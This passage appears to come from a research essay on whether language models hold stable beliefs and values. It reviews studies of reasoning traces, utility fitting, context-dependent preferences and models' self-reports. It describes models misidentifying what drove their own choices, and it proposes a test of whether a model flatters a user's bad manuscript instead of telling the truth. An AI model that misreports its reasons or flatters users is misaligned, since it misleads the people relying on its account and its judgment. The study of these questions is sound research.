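A single run may even contain several points of view. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, collected traces for 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the distinct perspectives in each. In DeepSeek-R1's trace for rewriting a sentence about hatred and fire, Gemini found seven. One proposed new wordings, and another objected when a proposal added an idea missing from the original. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, showed only one perspective on the same task. Across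 all the problems, traces from reasoning models contained more questions followed by answers and more shifts of perspective than those from comparable ordinary models, even when the researchers controlled for length.

Gemini could have found several voices where only one author was thinking aloud. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates without speaker labels, and it assigned 82 percent of the words to the right speaker in two-person debates and 69 percent in four-person debates. But those transcripts all had more than one speaker, so counting the voices Gemini finds in one person's private notes would be a better test of this risk.

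Kim and colleagues also strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, so the conversational style seems to help. But the model also checked its results more often, so the gain doesn't prove that separate characters caused it. They take no position on whether a reasoning trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

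If there are such voices, the trace works somewhat like a committee meeting, where one member's objection isn't the committee's decision and doesn't show that the decision will be unstable. Forcing an early answer could elicit one voice's objection instead of the model's final judgment. That can't explain the 60 percent in the example, where every run finished, but it may explain similar dips in studies that cut traces short.

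What we should treat as holding the attitude depends on what someone wants to predict. In a long conversation, the user needs later answers in the run to be consistent with earlier ones. A company that sends the same question to a model thousands of times needs to know how the runs behave as a group. The trained model, with its usual instructions and thinking budget, is a better candidate for holding an attitude that lasts from one conversation to the next than any single run or a voice that exists for 300 tokens.

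### Coherent values and the evidence against them

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for counting a model's internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representation should be right about things the model could have learned, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. Accuracy has no agreed meaning for the novel question, but the other three standards still apply. Changing answers are evidence mainly about coherence and show nothing about use.

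The best-known case for coherent values in models is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues. As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, describe it, the study asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. It then fitted an average utility μ and an amount of noise σ to each outcome. In a model of this kind, the chance of choosing A over B is

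P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. Larger models fitted this better, and the results survived translation and rewording. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The answers about the novel also fit this formula. The gap between telling the friend and keeping quiet would be 1.28 units of noise without thinking, 0.25 after 1,000 tokens and 1.04 after 8,000. The order of preference stays the same, with telling her ranked first in all three cases. But the formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, so this question alone can't show whether the model's preference for frankness was weaker at 1,000 tokens or its answers were just less consistent.

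Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such values stay the same when the task changes. Five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task at all, and could always reason for up to 768 tokens first. Their overall rankings of 50 outcomes were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

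They also compared exchange rates, such as how much money equals one life. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of context, because noise alone would make the five estimates differ. The ranking of countries on traits such as "better vibes" is cleaner evidence. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons. Changing the temperature did so in 5 percent, the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

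The changes are harder to interpret because a vlog script is written for the user to read out as their own words, so a model may choose what suits the user. In Schwitzgebel's terms, that would be an excused deviation, much as an actor's lines are no evidence of the actor's beliefs. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. Their results are strong evidence against treating one precise exchange rate as a fixed value of the model. But the broad order is stable, as we would expect if the models had some standing preferences.

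In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) ask whether models can identify what drives their choices. They had four families of models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. From 400 problems of each kind, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. For example, a model might give efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, A's score relative to B is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. That corresponds to a 38 percent chance of choosing A, so the model is more likely to choose B, and safety drives that choice.

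The estimated weights correctly predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems. When asked for the most important attribute, the models named the one with the largest estimated influence only 61 percent of the time. Some of these mismatches occurred because attributes had similar estimated influence, but in other cases the models seem to have misidentified which attribute mattered most to their choices. Across the mismatches, removing the attribute with the largest estimated influence from the question changed the choice 59 percent of the time, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36 percent of the time.

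Thinking seems to have helped some models report what drove their choices. For GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3, the stated reason matched the estimated driver more often with thinking in all three themes. When GPT-5-mini chose software, the match rose from 62 to 77 percent. The match fell in all three themes for Ministral, but its thinking and non-thinking settings were two differently trained versions of the model. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak form of belief that is specific to these decisions. That seems about right, since a model can choose consistently between invented drugs without having a general view about how much safety matters.

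### A practical test

To find out whether a real model holds a view about the novel, a researcher could start with 100 fresh runs at each of five thinking budgets. The prompts should vary the wording and the order of the options in the same way at every budget. For each run, they would record the answer, the stated confidence, the actual length of the reasoning and whether the model finished thinking. Adding longer budgets would show whether the answers converge. The confidence ratings would help distinguish a model that is unsure in each run from one that is confident in each run but gives different answers across runs.

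The researcher should next correct for noise. With 100 runs per budget, the drop from 90 to 60 percent is about five times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. The difference between 90 and 85 percent is only about one standard error, and detecting it reliably would take almost 700 runs per budget. The researcher should also choose the questions in advance and include many of them, to avoid picking out a chance dip.

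Another test is whether the model's answers change in response to reasons. The model should say yes more often if the friend is about to spend her savings on printing the novel, and less often if she is dying and the book is already in the shops. Her name should make no difference. Suppose many of the runs that end in no contain the argument that she never asked for an opinion. The researcher could delete that argument from those traces and let the model continue, then repeat the test, instead deleting an equally long stretch that contains no argument. If only the first deletion changes the answer back to yes, the argument probably caused the change. Adding "she has not asked for your opinion" to the question should then also make the model say yes less often when it answers without thinking.

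The last check is whether the judgment guides action. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that believing a claim requires living accordingly, not just endorsing it. The researcher could give the model a bad manuscript from a user who says it took six years to write, and see whether the model tells the user that the book is bad. If the model says yes to the question in 85 percent of runs but tells only 30 percent of such users the truth, it often fails to act on its own judgment. A developer's instruction to encourage new writers might excuse some of these failures, so the researcher should also run the test without one.

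Suppose the dip at 1,000 tokens comes from the objection that the friend never asked, the model answers that objection in longer runs, and it is usually honest about the manuscript. Then it would be fair to say the model favors telling her but can be temporarily argued out of it. If it instead praises the manuscript in most runs, the three percentages would show only how it answers questions about honesty.
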